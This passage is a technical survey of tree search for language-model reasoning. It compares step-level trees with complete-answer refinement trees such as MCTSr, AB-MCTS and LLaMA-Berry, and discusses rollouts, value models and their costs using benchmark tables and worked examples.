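| Method | GSM8K, 8 iterations | GSM8K, 16 iterations | AIME 2024, 8 iterations | AIME 2024, 16 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-refine in a single line | 78.9% | 78.2% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
| Tree, model grades its own answers | 82.0% | 81.4% | 6.7% | 6.7% |
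| Tree, trained scorer | 95.0% | 96.1% | 16.7% | 26.7% |

A single chain of thought solved 76.6% of the GSM8K problems. Eight rounds of plain self-refine added 2.3 percentage points, and eight more rounds added nothing. The tree added about three more points, which fits the idea that it recovers some answers that a later critique would have spoiled. Without the trained scorer, doubling the tree's iterations did not help. On AIME, the model solved two problems with each of these three methods. The trained scorer made a much larger difference, but it both guided the search and picked the final answer, so the last row does not show how much the tree itself improved.

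### Many versions of one mistake

When the model rewrites an answer, it tends to keep the same approach. If the first answer to the pens problem prices pens individually, a critique may lead the model to tidy the arithmetic or add a check, but every version will still give $30. The tree can therefore contain near-identical answers, much like the near-identical steps that Huang and colleagues measured in step trees.

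This also makes the tree a poor basis for a vote, because its answers are not independent samples. In the diagram above, two of the three answers are $30, but the model produced C by rewriting B, and B by rewriting A. More rewrites of A could add to the majority for $30 without adding any evidence for it.

A dummy root such as "I don't know" gives some protection because it contains no approach to copy, so every rewrite of it is in effect a fresh answer. But almost any real attempt will get a higher grade than "I don't know", so under the rule for full expansion the root gets no more children once it has its preset number. If that number is two, the search gets two independent starts, however many iterations it runs. In LLaMA-Berry, the tree grows from a solution the model has already written, so every other answer in the tree descends from it.

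### Adaptive Branching MCTS: start again or refine

*Wider or Deeper?* (Inoue, Misaki and colleagues, 2025), from the Japanese company Sakana AI, introduces Adaptive Branching MCTS (AB-MCTS), in which the number of new answers is set during the search. Repeated sampling generates a new answer every time and never improves a promising one, while sequential refinement keeps revising one answer even if it began badly. Standard MCTS does some of both, but with a fixed number of children per node, a limit that AB-MCTS removes. The method is meant for tasks where a program can score an answer, for example by running code against tests, so it does not depend on the model evaluating its own work.

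Every node has an extra option, which Inoue and colleagues call the GEN node, for generating a new child. At the root, this option produces a new answer to the question, and at any other node it produces another rewrite of that node's answer using the test feedback. Starting at the root, the search chooses between the GEN option and the existing children. If it chooses GEN, it calls the model once and adds the result to the tree. Otherwise it moves to one of the children and chooses again.

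UCT cannot make this choice because the GEN option has no child node with visits to count. AB-MCTS uses Thompson sampling instead. For each option, the program keeps a probability distribution over the score that the next answer would get. It draws a random value from each distribution and follows the option with the highest draw. An option with a high average is chosen often. An option with few results has a wide distribution, so it is sometimes chosen too, and the search explores without a separate bonus.

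One version of the method, AB-MCTS-A, groups all the existing children under a single "continue" option. When scores lie between 0 and 1, it can describe each option by a Beta distribution, a standard curve for an uncertain quantity in that range:

$$\text{Beta}\Big(0.5+\sum r,\;\; 0.5+\sum (1-r)\Big)$$

Here r stands for each score recorded under the option. Suppose a search for a program has produced two fresh answers, which passed 20% and 30% of the tests, and two refinements, which passed 70% and 80%. At the root, the GEN option has the distribution Beta(1, 2), with an average of 1/3, and the continue option has Beta(2, 1), with an average of 2/3. The search starts again if the GEN draw is the higher of the two, which has a probability of 1/6. If the next two refinements fail every test, the continue option becomes Beta(2, 3) and the probability of a fresh start rises to 2/5.

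The other version, AB-MCTS-M, treats each child and everything refined from it as a separate line of work. It models a score r in line j as

$$r = \alpha_j + \sigma_y\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha_j = \mu + \sigma_\alpha\,\epsilon_j$$

where α_j is the quality of the line, μ is the average quality of all lines, σ_α is how much the lines differ, σ_y is how much scores vary within a line, and the ε terms are random noise. A fresh answer would open a new line, so its expected quality is μ, with a spread that depends on σ_α. If the existing lines have all scored about 0.5, a new one probably will too. If one has scored 0.2 and another 0.8, the next could be much better or much worse, and the wide distribution makes a fresh start more likely to win the draw.

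Inoue and colleagues tested both versions with GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3, allowing up to 128 calls per problem in most experiments. On CodeContest, a set of competitive programming problems, every version of AB-MCTS with GPT-4o beat repeated sampling and a standard MCTS with five children per node at the full budget. The results with DeepSeek-V3 were closer, and on LiveCodeBench, a similar test, standard MCTS came first.

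They also ran three machine-learning contests with GPT-4o. Among the simpler methods, sequential refinement did best on a contest about the properties of materials, where repeated sampling did not improve at all, but repeated sampling was well ahead on one about requests for free pizza. AB-MCTS-M did well on all three, which is useful when nobody knows beforehand whether repeated sampling or refinement will work better. However, they ran each contest only once, because testing one candidate could take an hour on a GPU.

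On ARC-AGI, repeated sampling remained the most efficient method. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the models had to find the rule that turns one grid into the other and write it as a program. A program based on the wrong rule may not contain much worth refining, which could explain why fresh attempts did so well.

#### Several models in one tree

The same choice can include which model to call. In the version that Inoue and colleagues tested, every node has a separate GEN option for each model, and Thompson sampling picks among them according to how well each model's answers have scored so far. The test used the 120 public puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to ARC-AGI-1 on which the best models of early 2025 scored under 5%. The search could make up to 250 calls per puzzle, and each program was scored by the number of example pairs it got right.

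Repeated sampling with OpenAI's o4-mini found a correct program for 23% of the puzzles. AB-MCTS with the same model reached 27.5%, a difference of about five puzzles, and most of the gap appeared after the first 50 calls. Adding DeepSeek-R1 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro raised the figure to just over 30%. All three are reasoning models, so each node held the result of a long chain of thought, and the search did not need to divide that reasoning into steps.

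These figures are oracle accuracy, which counts a puzzle as solved if any of the 250 attempts was right. The contest allows two submissions, and when a simple rule chose two programs from the combined search, the score fell to 19.2%.

Sakana AI's *Inference-Time Scaling and Collective Intelligence for Frontier AI* describes a puzzle that no single model solved. o4-mini wrote an incorrect program, which DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro used as a hint to produce a correct one. A second model may be a better critic because it does not share the first one's tendencies. But the experiment did not include repeated sampling from all three models, so it is unclear how much of the last gain came from refining one another's answers and how much from having three different models try the puzzle. *MARTI-MARS²* (2026) has since applied the method to code generation, with a separate GEN option for each agent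 in a team.

AB-MCTS does not consider how much of its budget remains when it chooses its next step. The remaining budget matters because an answer generated early can be refined many times, while one generated on the last call cannot be refined at all. *Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs* (2026) describes BG-MCTS, a search that adjusts to the remaining budget. As its tokens run out, it becomes less likely to add children or explore neglected branches and more likely to refine what it already has. Its nodes can also hold unfinished answers.

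### Trees of programs

*An AI system to help scientists write expert-level empirical software* (2025) describes a search in which each node is a scored program. Like MCTSr, the search picks the best candidate from the entire tree, so it can return to any earlier program when the current branch stops improving. Its exploration term compares a node's visits with the whole tree's total, which avoids MCTSr's problem of comparing bonuses that depend on different parents.

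*OptiML* (2026) uses a tree to speed up programs for graphics processors. Each edge is an edit that the language model proposes based on measurements of where the program loses time. Some edits slow the program down but make a larger improvement possible later. The tree can keep a slower version and try a few edits to it, whereas a method that kept only the fastest version would discard it.

In *HarnessFlow* (2026), each node is an entire agent harness (the software around a language model that lets it work as an agent), together with its test score and records of its runs. The search chooses which harness to revise from a shortlist of the highest-scoring ones. The coding agent that writes the next version may also look at code and results from other harnesses. In MCTSr, by contrast, a rewrite draws on only one answer, so it can't use good ideas from other branches.

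Tests measure whether a program works, but they are a rough guide to which program to work on next. *Make Every Expansion Count* (Sharony, Greenberg and colleagues, 2026) points out that two programs can pass the same share of tests when one has a single small error and the other has several faults that affect one another. In its system, CodeTriage, a small language model reads the test output, the diagnosis of the failure and a description of each proposed edit. The model predicts how many more repairs the program would need after each edit, and the search tries the most promising edit first.

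Sharony and colleagues compared search methods on the same trees, which they generated in advance with three edits per program and up to four rounds of repair, so a tree could contain 120 revised programs. On 5,001 trees that contained a working program, random choice needed 16.54 revisions on average to find one, AB-MCTS needed 14.59 and CodeTriage needed 11.54. The scores that AB-MCTS relies on saved it only about two revisions compared with random choice. CodeTriage's lead was much smaller when eleven other models wrote the repairs. With 16 revisions allowed, it solved 84.8% of problems, compared with 83.8% for REx, an earlier method that relies on test results.

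The same work supports choosing from the whole tree, since one program's second-best edit can be more promising than another program's best. Sharony and colleagues trained one model to rank only the edits to the same program and another to rank all the untried edits together. On a separate set of trees, the search needed 13.32 revisions with the first model and 12.20 with the second.

### When no answer is nearly right

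A better search can find a working program sooner, but only if the model proposing the edits produces one. Sharony and colleagues gave the same 44,794 faulty programs to four models and recorded how often the tree contained a working version within four rounds. With Qwen3-Coder-30B proposing the edits, 27.5% of the trees had none, compared with 8.4% for Qwen3-Coder-Next, a stronger model from the same family.

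Some of those starting programs may have used an approach that small edits could not fix. A method like AB-MCTS can abandon such a program and generate a new one, which helps if the model sometimes produces a better approach. Starting over helps less on problems like those in AIME 2024, where Llama-3.1-8B solved two of 30 with or without tree search until it had a trained scorer. If nearly all the new answers are wrong and the model cannot identify the one closest to being right, the search has no good basis for choosing between them, and the model's critiques are as likely to lead away from a correct idea as towards one.

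## How the two kinds of node compare

A step tree and a complete-answer tree can use the same selection rule and backpropagation, but a solution is a whole path in a step tree and a single node in a complete-answer tree.

### Three kinds of node

In *When LLM Meets Tree Search*, Wei and colleagues sort nodes into three kinds. A trace-based node holds all the reasoning so far, as in ReST-MCTS*, a system that searches for good solutions to train on. A state-action node holds the current state and the next step, as in RAP and AlphaLLM. A terminal-state node holds a finished solution, as in MCTSr and LLaMA-Berry.

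Trace-based and state-action nodes are both step nodes. Adding the same step to the same text always gives the same result, so a program can list states and actions separately or merge them into one sequence without changing the solution. The model usually writes both in one sentence. The two kinds of node differ in the text that the scorer reads. With trace-based nodes, it reads the whole partial solution. With state-action nodes, it reads only the latest step and the state before it, which is simpler but can hide a contradiction. For example, if a solution proves in step 2 that x is even and then sets x = 7 in step 6, a scorer that reads only step 6 and the state before it can't detect the contradiction unless that state includes the fact that x is even.

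*A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) divides nodes by size instead, into tokens, steps and solutions. It describes steps as the most common choice, because searching token by token takes far more computation. It does not count independent sampling as a complete-answer tree, since no answer is derived from another. Best-of-N samples answers independently, so it is a poor stand-in for a method like MCTSr, although several experiments use it as the only alternative to a step tree.

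### What a child keeps and what it can repair

A child node that adds a step keeps its parent's text word for word, while one that rewrites the answer can change any part of it, including the parts that were right. In AB-MCTS, the model reads every earlier draft on the path and the feedback on each, so it can return to an idea it dropped two drafts ago. However, the prompt grows by at least one full answer per level.

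This difference determines which mistakes take few tokens to fix. Suppose a solution has eight steps of 50 tokens each, and only the last step is wrong. A step tree can keep the first seven steps and sample four new endings using 200 tokens. A complete-answer tree has to write all 400 tokens again, plus a critique, and the seven good steps have to stay correct in the new version. If each one does with probability 0.98, all seven stay correct 87% of the time.

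If the mistake is in the first step, the advantage can reverse. The step tree has to return to the root and find a better first step, unless the model notices and corrects the mistake in a later step. If the model writes a good first step 30% of the time, four samples have a 76% chance of including at least one, but if it does so 5% of the time, the chance is only 19%. A critique of a complete answer can identify a mistake in the first step as readily as in the last, and one rewrite can then fix that step and everything that followed from it. But this requires the model to notice the mistake, and it may not if it rarely writes a good first step itself.

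Neither design deals well with a wrong overall approach. In a step tree, the first step or two usually fix the approach, so the only alternatives are the few children near the root. In a complete-answer tree, a critique can reject the approach, but the model tends to keep it when it rewrites. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) gives an example from program verification, where a model must write a proof that the proof checker Lean accepts. An agent that kept working on its proofs in a loop solved 95.0% of 423 problems with GPT-5.4. With the smaller GPT-5.4-mini, raising the loop limit from 10 to 50 solved only three more problems in a hard subset. The paper proposes searching over partial proofs to counter this kind of anchoring, in which a model stays too close to what it has already tried.

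### Where credit and blame can go

A step tree can in principle locate a mistake. If the children of one step keep failing while its sibling's children keep succeeding, the values show which step to avoid. A low score on a complete answer shows only that something in 400 tokens is wrong, and the model has to find the mistake when it writes the critique.

In practice, scores on early steps are less reliable. Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi (2025) tested this in *Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs*, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B and a process reward model, a separately trained model that scores individual reasoning steps. The correlation between a step's score and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and about 0.37 ten steps earlier. For most of the solution, the correlation was lower on problem types that the scorer had not seen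 in training.

Their results also suggest that it is better to score finished solutions than partial ones. Across 23 sets of maths problems, greedy best-first search, which always expands the highest-scoring partial solution, reached only 46.0% accuracy, while MCTS reached 71.2% with the same scorer. MCTS built its tree from steps but scored only the finished solutions at the ends of its rollouts, so the unreliable early scores never entered the tree. Best-of-N, which also scored only the last step of each solution, reached 72.7% with far fewer tokens, though its accuracy was not significantly different from that of MCTS.

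### What an iteration costs

This comparison uses the same eight-step, 400-token solution and assumes that the step tree samples four children at each expansion and that a critique takes 150 tokens. The first iteration of the step tree generates four candidate first steps, which take 200 tokens. A rollout then continues one of them through the remaining seven steps, which adds 350 tokens for a total of 550. If the rollout also samples four candidates at each step and keeps the best, as RAP does with its sub-questions, it takes 7 × 4 × 50 = 1,400 tokens, and the iteration takes 1,600. In the other design, a critique and rewrite take 150 + 400 = 550 tokens, the same as the step-tree iteration that samples one candidate per rollout step.

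| Design | Tokens in the first iteration | Tokens that must be written in sequence | Tokens before the first full answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step tree, single-path rollout | 550 | 400 | 550 |
| Step tree, four candidates per rollout step | 1,600 | 400 | 1,600 |
| Step tree, no rollout | 200 | 50 | at least 1,600 |
| Critique and rewrite | 550 | 550 | 400 |

The last column assumes that the complete-answer tree starts from the model's ordinary first attempt. A step tree without rollouts has no answer until one branch reaches the bottom, which takes eight expansions even if the search never switches branches.

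Step-tree iterations use fewer tokens as the search moves deeper, because less of the solution remains to be written. Expanding a node that already holds four steps takes 350 tokens (200 for the children and 150 for the rollout), while a rewrite takes 550 at any depth. The step tree also has far more possible nodes to explore. With four children per node and eight levels, it has 65,536 possible complete paths, and 32 iterations add at most 128 nodes. A complete-answer tree that allows two rewrites per answer fills four levels below the root with 30 iterations.

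The two designs also differ in how much work can run at once. A model can write four sibling steps simultaneously, since they all continue the same text, but it can't start a rewrite until the critique is finished. Run one at a time, 32 iterations require up to 12,800 tokens in sequence for the step tree with rollouts and 17,600 for critique and rewrite. Independent samples need only 400. Either search can run several iterations at once, but it then has to choose some branches without the scores from iterations still running.

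These figures all exclude scoring calls. A step tree may score four children per expansion as well as the end of each rollout, while a complete-answer tree scores one new answer per iteration. However, that one score can take many calls. LLaMA-Berry compares answers in pairs, and 16 answers make 120 pairs. GenPRM-7B, a process reward model, writes an analysis of every step before it gives a verdict, which means eight analyses for a finished eight-step solution.

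### LLaMA-Berry's comparison with step trees

The best-known comparison of the two designs is in the LLaMA-Berry paper. Zhang and colleagues tested their method against several others, using LLaMA-3-8B-Instruct, on GSM8K, its harder variant GSM-Hard, and MATH500, a sample of 500 competition problems.

| Method | Node | Iterations or samples | GSM8K | GSM-Hard | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
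| Chain of thought with examples | none | 1 | 74.5% | 25.6% | 17.8% |
| Self-consistency | none | 128 | 84.7% | 31.2% | 33.8% |
| Tree of Thoughts | step | 32 | 69.1% | 19.6% | 13.6% |
| RAP | step | 32 | 80.6% | 29.6% | 18.8% |
| rStar, majority vote | step | 32 | 88.7% | 33.4% | 38.3% |
| LLaMA-Berry, majority vote | complete answer | 8 | 86.4% | 30.2% | 35.2% |
| LLaMA-Berry, majority vote | complete answer | 16 | 88.1% | 31.5% | 39.6% |

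On MATH500, LLaMA-Berry has more than twice RAP's accuracy with half the iterations. But rStar, which builds step trees as RAP does, also has more than twice RAP's accuracy. rStar and LLaMA-Berry differ by 1.3 points on MATH500, or six or seven problems, which is within the range of chance. rStar is slightly ahead on the other two tests.

The methods in the table differ in almost everything besides node type, so comparing them doesn't isolate what node type contributes. RAP's model scores its own steps. rStar continues to a final answer instead of scoring steps, and rewards the path according to how often the model reaches that answer. LLaMA-Berry uses a trained scorer. On a closely related model, the trained scorer accounted for 13 points of accuracy on GSM8K with the nodes unchanged. rStar also uses five kinds of prompt, while RAP uses one.

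The methods also choose their final answers differently. Zhang and colleagues took the figures for the other methods from the rStar paper, in which Qi and colleagues ran RAP and Tree of Thoughts with their original selection rules rather than a majority vote. With a vote, RAP's score on GSM8K rose from 80.6% to 81.4%. The rStar row also leaves out the gain from rStar's second model, which raised its scores to 91.1% on GSM8K and 42.9% on MATH500, both higher than LLaMA-Berry's majority-vote scores. LLaMA-Berry also reports 63.8% on MATH500 under a different measure, for which the step trees have no figures.

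Zhang and colleagues emphasise that LLaMA-Berry needs half of rStar's iterations and an eighth of self-consistency's samples. Under the token assumptions above, its 16 rewrites use 8,800 tokens and self-consistency's 128 samples use 51,200, so LLaMA-Berry uses closer to a sixth of the tokens, before counting scoring. RAP's 32 iterations could use anywhere from 17,600 to 51,200 tokens, depending on how it does its rollouts.

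### Changing the node and keeping the search

*Aligning Tree-Search Policies with Fixed Token Budgets in Test-Time Scaling of LLMs*, the paper that introduced BG-MCTS, compares the two kinds of node more directly. It tests AB-MCTS-M with a full answer in each node and with a single step in each node. Both versions use the same language models, token budgets and process reward model (GenPRM-7B). The paper also tests a standard MCTS on steps, with two new children at each expansion. The table gives results for the hardest problems in MATH500 and for 120 university physics questions.

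| Test and model | Token budget | AB-MCTS-M, complete answers | AB-MCTS-M, steps | Standard MCTS, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 10,000 | 31.1% | 12.4% | 33.3% |
| Maths, Llama-3.1-8B | 30,000 | 34.3% | 20.9% | 43.0% |
| Maths, Qwen3-32B | 10,000 | 74.9% | 56.5% | 70.4% |
| Maths, Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 76.6% | 71.1% | 79.1% |
| Physics, Qwen3-32B | 10,000 | 24.7% | 21.4% | 29.4% |
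| Physics, Qwen3-32B | 30,000 | 25.6% | 28.1% | 35.6% |

Changing AB-MCTS-M from complete answers to steps made it much worse at maths, apparently mainly because it seldom finished an answer. On 60 AIME problems, with Llama-3.1-8B and 10,000 tokens per problem, the version with complete answers produced 317 finished answers in total, and the version with steps produced fewer than one on average per run. AB-MCTS-M has no limit on the number of children. When each child is a complete answer, every new child is something the search could return, but when each child is one step, the search may use its whole budget on opening steps. Standard MCTS with steps produced 188 finished answers on the same problems and was often more accurate than AB-MCTS-M with complete answers. The best node size therefore depends on how the search branches, so a test with one search algorithm can't show which size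 is best in general.

The complete-answer version in this experiment also differed from MCTSr. To extend a finished answer, the program added a sentence telling the model to think about the problem again. The model then continued from that text, so each child contained its parent's answer and another attempt, with no separate critique or clean rewrite.

Step nodes did better in the physics tests, but the scorer used the correct answers, which no real system would have. The program scored each unfinished solution by running five rollouts and taking the share that matched the correct answer, and it scored finished answers 1 or 0. The result suggests that step nodes benefit most when partial solutions can be scored accurately. In the maths tests, GenPRM-7B's scores were mostly near the top or bottom of the scale, so the search could filter out clearly bad steps but had little basis for ranking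 the rest.

*Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide* (2026) also points to the scores. It compared best-of-N, which chooses among whole answers, with beam search, which keeps a fixed number of the best partial solutions after each step. With the same process reward model, beam search did not consistently do better. Adding a penalty to make the search less sensitive to unreliable scores gave the best or joint best result in 14 of 16 combinations of model, test and budget, with the clearest benefit on the hardest problems. This is evidence that step scores contain useful information that a simple search fails to use, though the test did not include trees that rewrite answers.

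*Tree Search for LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) used trees to train agents that answer questions by searching for information, and compared branching at a random token with branching between whole agent steps. Branching between steps gave an average score of 50.0 against 46.2 on questions that need one fact, and 36.8 against 22.2 on questions that combine several. Branching at tokens did worse than training without a tree. The experiment concerns training, so it is only indirect evidence about search at answering time, but it agrees with the general preference for dividing the text where a unit of work ends.

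### Hybrids

Some systems combine the two designs. rStar has an action that writes all the remaining steps of a solution in one node, so its tree contains both short steps and long completions. BG-MCTS builds an answer step by step and can then continue reasoning past it. With 10,000 tokens per AIME problem, it produced 199 finished answers, about as many as standard MCTS, but 103 of them were correct, compared with 21 for standard MCTS. These totals count several answers to the same problem, so the gap in accuracy was much smaller (7.2% of problems against 3.9%).

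Wei and colleagues describe another mixture in RethinkMCTS, a system for writing code. It searches over reasoning steps, runs the resulting program, and uses the test feedback to rewrite the steps that failed. This lets the search keep the earlier reasoning and replace a bad step instead of abandoning everything below it.

Hybrids can also choose between starting over and revising. In *Compile to Compress* (2026), each node is a whole formal proof, which the language model revises using the proof checker's errors. On one problem from the Putnam mathematics competition, a random search found a valid proof after 45 nodes. A search guided by a value model needed five expansions, because the value model predicted that writing a new proof was more promising than repairing a failed one. This is a single example, but it shows how a complete-answer tree can avoid repeatedly revising a bad first draft.

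### Which tasks suit which node

Wei and colleagues recommend complete-answer nodes for code, because a half-written program usually can't run. They recommend state-action nodes for agents and for systems that look up documents, where each action returns a result that the search can use. Step nodes suit formal proofs unusually well, since the proof checker can report exactly what remains to be proved after each step, but *Compile to Compress* shows that whole proofs with error messages work too. These recommendations are reasonable given when feedback becomes available, but they don't come from experiments that compare the two kinds of node on the same task.

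For maths without a proof checker, the evidence is mixed. Wei and colleagues recommend trace-based nodes so that the scorer can read the whole derivation, yet their examples for maths include LLaMA-Berry, which stores complete answers. In the BG-MCTS paper, which design did better depended on the model, the budget and the branching rule. That comparison was run with Qwen3-32B's reasoning mode off, because long reasoning would have used up most of the tokens. It therefore left out the longest solutions, for which a step tree is deepest and a rewrite uses the most tokens.

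## Simulation: playing a partial solution out to an answer, or skipping it

In the pens problem, the true value of the intermediate step "40/12 = 3.33 packs" is the probability that the model reaches $36 after writing it. A rollout samples the outcome once. *TPPO* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models, notes that a trained value model estimates this probability without writing the continuation. Some systems instead have the language model rate the unfinished solution.

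### Full rollouts

At each step of a rollout, RAP samples several candidate actions, predicts the state that each leads to, and takes the action with the highest immediate score, rather than letting the model write on to the end. In maths problems, the full score for a sub-question combines the model's rating of its helpfulness with the level of agreement among several sampled answers to it. Sampling those answers takes a lot of computation, so RAP leaves that part of the score out during rollouts.

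On maths problems, RAP passes step scores back up the tree instead of a verdict on the final answer. A step's value is the highest average score, from that step onwards, of any path the search has followed through it. Suppose two paths share a first step, and one has scores of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7 while the other has 0.9, 0.3 and 0.6. Their averages are 0.8 and 0.6, so the first step's value is 0.8. One bad rollout therefore cannot lower a step's value. But the value depends on the model's own ratings of the steps, so a fluent path to the wrong answer, $30, can score as well as a path to the right one, $36.

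A Go program can throw away the moves of a playout because they take only microseconds to generate. Text takes much longer, which is a reason to keep it. *MCTS-Reasoning* (2026), a technical specification for this kind of search, turns every step of a rollout into a node. A first iteration that writes eight steps adds eight nodes instead of one, and a later iteration can branch from the fifth step without rewriting the first four. The tree also contains a complete answer as soon as one rollout finishes. However, each kept step uses up one of the limited number of children its parent can have, even if the step is poor. RAP's pseudocode also stores the candidates it generates during rollouts.

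*MCTS-Reasoning* scores only finished solutions. A rollout that reaches the depth limit without an answer gets a score of 0, so a correct but long-winded solution can count as a failure. With 32 iterations and a limit of eight steps per rollout, the search makes at most 32 scoring calls but up to 288 calls to write steps.

A model does not have to stop after every step of a rollout, however. Luo, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Improve Mathematical Reasoning in Language Models by Automated Process Supervision* that a model can write everything up to the answer with little more overhead than a single step. This applies more to the number of calls than to the number of tokens, since seven steps still take about seven times as many tokens as one.

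Luo and colleagues used rollouts to find the first mistake in a solution whose correct answer they knew. They sampled several continuations from the midpoint. If at least one reached the right answer, they looked for the mistake in the second half, and otherwise in the first half, then repeated the test on that half. With eight rollouts per test, an eight-step solution needs about 24 rollouts, instead of the 64 needed to test every step. The method produces training data for step scorers and can't run at answering time, when the correct answer is unknown. It can also miss a mistake, because a rollout measures whether the model can still succeed from a step, not whether the step is correct, and a model sometimes makes an error and later corrects it.

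### How noisy a rollout is

Suppose that the model succeeds from a node with probability p, and that a perfect scorer gives each rollout 1 or 0. After n independent rollouts, the standard error of their average, which is the typical size of its error, is

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If rollouts from a node succeed half the time, the standard error of its estimated success rate is 0.5 after one rollout, 0.25 after four and about 0.09 after thirty. A single rollout scores either 0 or 1, so its estimate is always off by 0.5.

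The search mostly has to identify the better of two nodes. The table compares nodes with success rates of 70% and 50%, each given the same number of rollouts.

| Rollouts per node | Better node has the higher average | Tie | Worse node has the higher average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 35% | 50% | 15% |
| 4 | 60% | 24% | 17% |
| 30 | 93% | 3% | 4% |

Few language-model searches have enough compute for thirty rollouts per node. Every rollout below a node also counts towards that node's average, which partly makes up for this. If a search spreads 32 iterations evenly over four first steps, each first step gets eight results, and its average has a standard error of about 0.18. The newest nodes have only one result each.

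A language model's rollout is more informative than a random playout in Go. A random playout shows how the game would end if both players moved at random, whereas the model that writes the rollout also writes the final answer, so its success rate is the quantity the search needs to estimate. A strong model may also succeed almost always from a good step and almost never from a bad one, which reduces the noise. At a success rate of p = 0.95, the standard error of a single rollout is about 0.22.

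In Go, a stronger playout policy could make the whole search weaker. Silver and Tesauro's *Monte-Carlo Simulation Balancing* trained playouts so that the two players' mistakes would cancel out, instead of training them to win. On a 5×5 board, the resulting playouts had half the mean squared error of random ones. Text has no second player whose mistakes must cancel the first player's, so the Go result is a weaker argument against using a stronger playout policy there.

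The stronger objection is that a good model's rollouts are least noisy on problems where it hardly needs a search. On a hard problem, it may succeed from a promising step 30% or 50% of the time, so a single rollout is almost as noisy as a random playout. The figures above also assume a perfect scorer. If the scorer wrongly accepts $30, rollouts that end in $30 will raise the value of the wrong step, and running more of them will not correct it.

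### Training a value model to replace the rollout

A value model moves most of the sampling from answering time to training time. Feng and colleagues first fine-tuned LLaMA2-7B to solve problems step by step. For GSM8K and Game24, they sampled 100 solutions to each training problem from each of three versions of the model, saved at different points in its training. They removed duplicates and kept up to 17 solutions per version, or 51 per problem. A solution with the right answer got the label +1 and any other got −1, and every step inherited the label of its solution. They then trained a second copy of the model to predict the label z from each partial solution s_t, using the loss

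$$\sum_t \big(v(s_t)-z\big)^2$$

This makes the value model learn an average. If ten sampled solutions begin with the same step and six of them end correctly, the prediction with the lowest loss for that step is (6 − 4)/10 = 0.2, or a 60% chance of success. A correct step in a failed solution gets the label −1, but successful solutions that share the step offset it. Solutions rarely share long passages word for word, so the model needs data to generalise from similar ones. When Feng and colleagues raised the number of samples from 17 to 50 per problem, the accuracy of their AlphaZero-style search on GSM8K rose from 49.7% to 52.7%.

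With a value model, the search can update the tree as soon as it adds a node. Feng and colleagues compared this with a classic version that passed scores up only from finished answers. On Game24, which takes four steps, the classic version solved 69.3% of the puzzles with 649 tokens on average. A variant that updated the tree early solved 71.3% with 670 tokens. They call that variant MCTS-Rollout, although it doesn't play solutions out. The difference was much larger in the writing task, where the trees had 64 levels and each node was a single token. The classic version reached an average reward of 0.16 with 592 model calls, and the AlphaZero-style version reached 2.22 with 186 calls.

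#### One step ahead

*ReST-RL* (2025) describes a compromise between a full rollout and a direct estimate. The model samples one more step, the value model scores the result, and the search averages several such scores. The paper proves that this has lower variance than full rollouts under certain assumptions. Suppose a node's true value is 0.5, and the next step is equally likely to raise it to 0.6 or lower it to 0.4. A one-step sample then has a standard deviation of 0.1, while a full rollout, which ends in either 0 or 1, has a standard deviation of 0.5. If the scorer adds independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 in both cases, the totals are about 0.22 and 0.54.

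The proof assumes that the scorer is unbiased and that its errors are as small on partial solutions as on finished ones. The weak early scores in Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi's test suggest that the second assumption often fails.

*VinePPO* (2024) compares sampled continuations with a trained value network while training a model to reason. It treats the average result of 256 continuations from each step as that step's true value. The value network's accuracy rose to about 65% during training, while estimates from fresh continuations were 70–90% accurate throughout. The network often rated hopeless partial solutions as good, and its errors grew in later steps, perhaps because early steps look more like the training data. The sampled estimates improved towards the end of a solution, as the standard-error formula predicts if the outcome is nearly settled by then. This is good evidence that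 rollouts are more accurate than a value network when the correct answer is available to check them, as it is in training. At answering time, an imperfect scorer has to rate the rollouts too.

### AlphaMath and the cheaper beam search

A separate value model has to reread the whole partial solution for every score. Feng and colleagues found that sharing most of one network between the value model and the model that writes the steps cut the time to score a set of new steps from 1.03 seconds to 0.12. In *AlphaMath Almost Zero*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) also shared the network, adding one small output layer to a language model so that it both writes steps and predicts their value.

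AlphaMath needs only questions and final answers for training, about 15,000 pairs. In each of three rounds, the system built ten trees per question with up to 40 iterations per tree. The value model scored unfinished nodes, while finished ones got +1 or −1 depending on whether they matched the known answer. At first the value layer had random weights and predicted values near 0, so the useful information came from the finished solutions. The system then sampled up to four correct and four incorrect solutions per question. It trained the writer on the correct ones and the value layer on both.

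Chen and colleagues used each step's average value in the tree as its training target, whereas Feng and colleagues had used the result of one solution. If the search has visited the $36 solution below step A five times and the $30 solution once, the target for step A is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. Step A therefore gets credit for its successful branch even when it appears in the $30 solution. The target is also higher than the model's ordinary success rate might justify, because the search revisits successful branches more often.

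When the model is answering a question, it has no known answer to check against, so the value layer scores finished solutions as well, which makes its mistakes more harmful. On test problems, the values of steps in incorrect solutions clustered near −1 and +1, the ends of the scale, so the search gave some wrong solutions almost the highest possible value.

Chen and colleagues considered the full search too slow for practical use because it needs many passes to build reliable averages. They proposed step-level beam search, which has no visit counts or backpropagation. The model writes five candidate next steps for each partial solution it has kept, the value layer scores them, and the program keeps the best one or the best few. If the program keeps only one, it can show the user each step right after choosing it. The table gives results on MATH, a set of competition problems.

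| Method | Accuracy | Average time per problem |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy decoding | 53.6% | 1.6 s |
| Majority vote over 5 solutions | 61.8% | 2.9 s |
| Beam search, 1 partial solution kept | 62.8% | 3.1 s |
| Beam search, 3 partial solutions kept | 66.3% | 2.3 s |
| MCTS, 40 iterations | 64.0% | 10.1 s |

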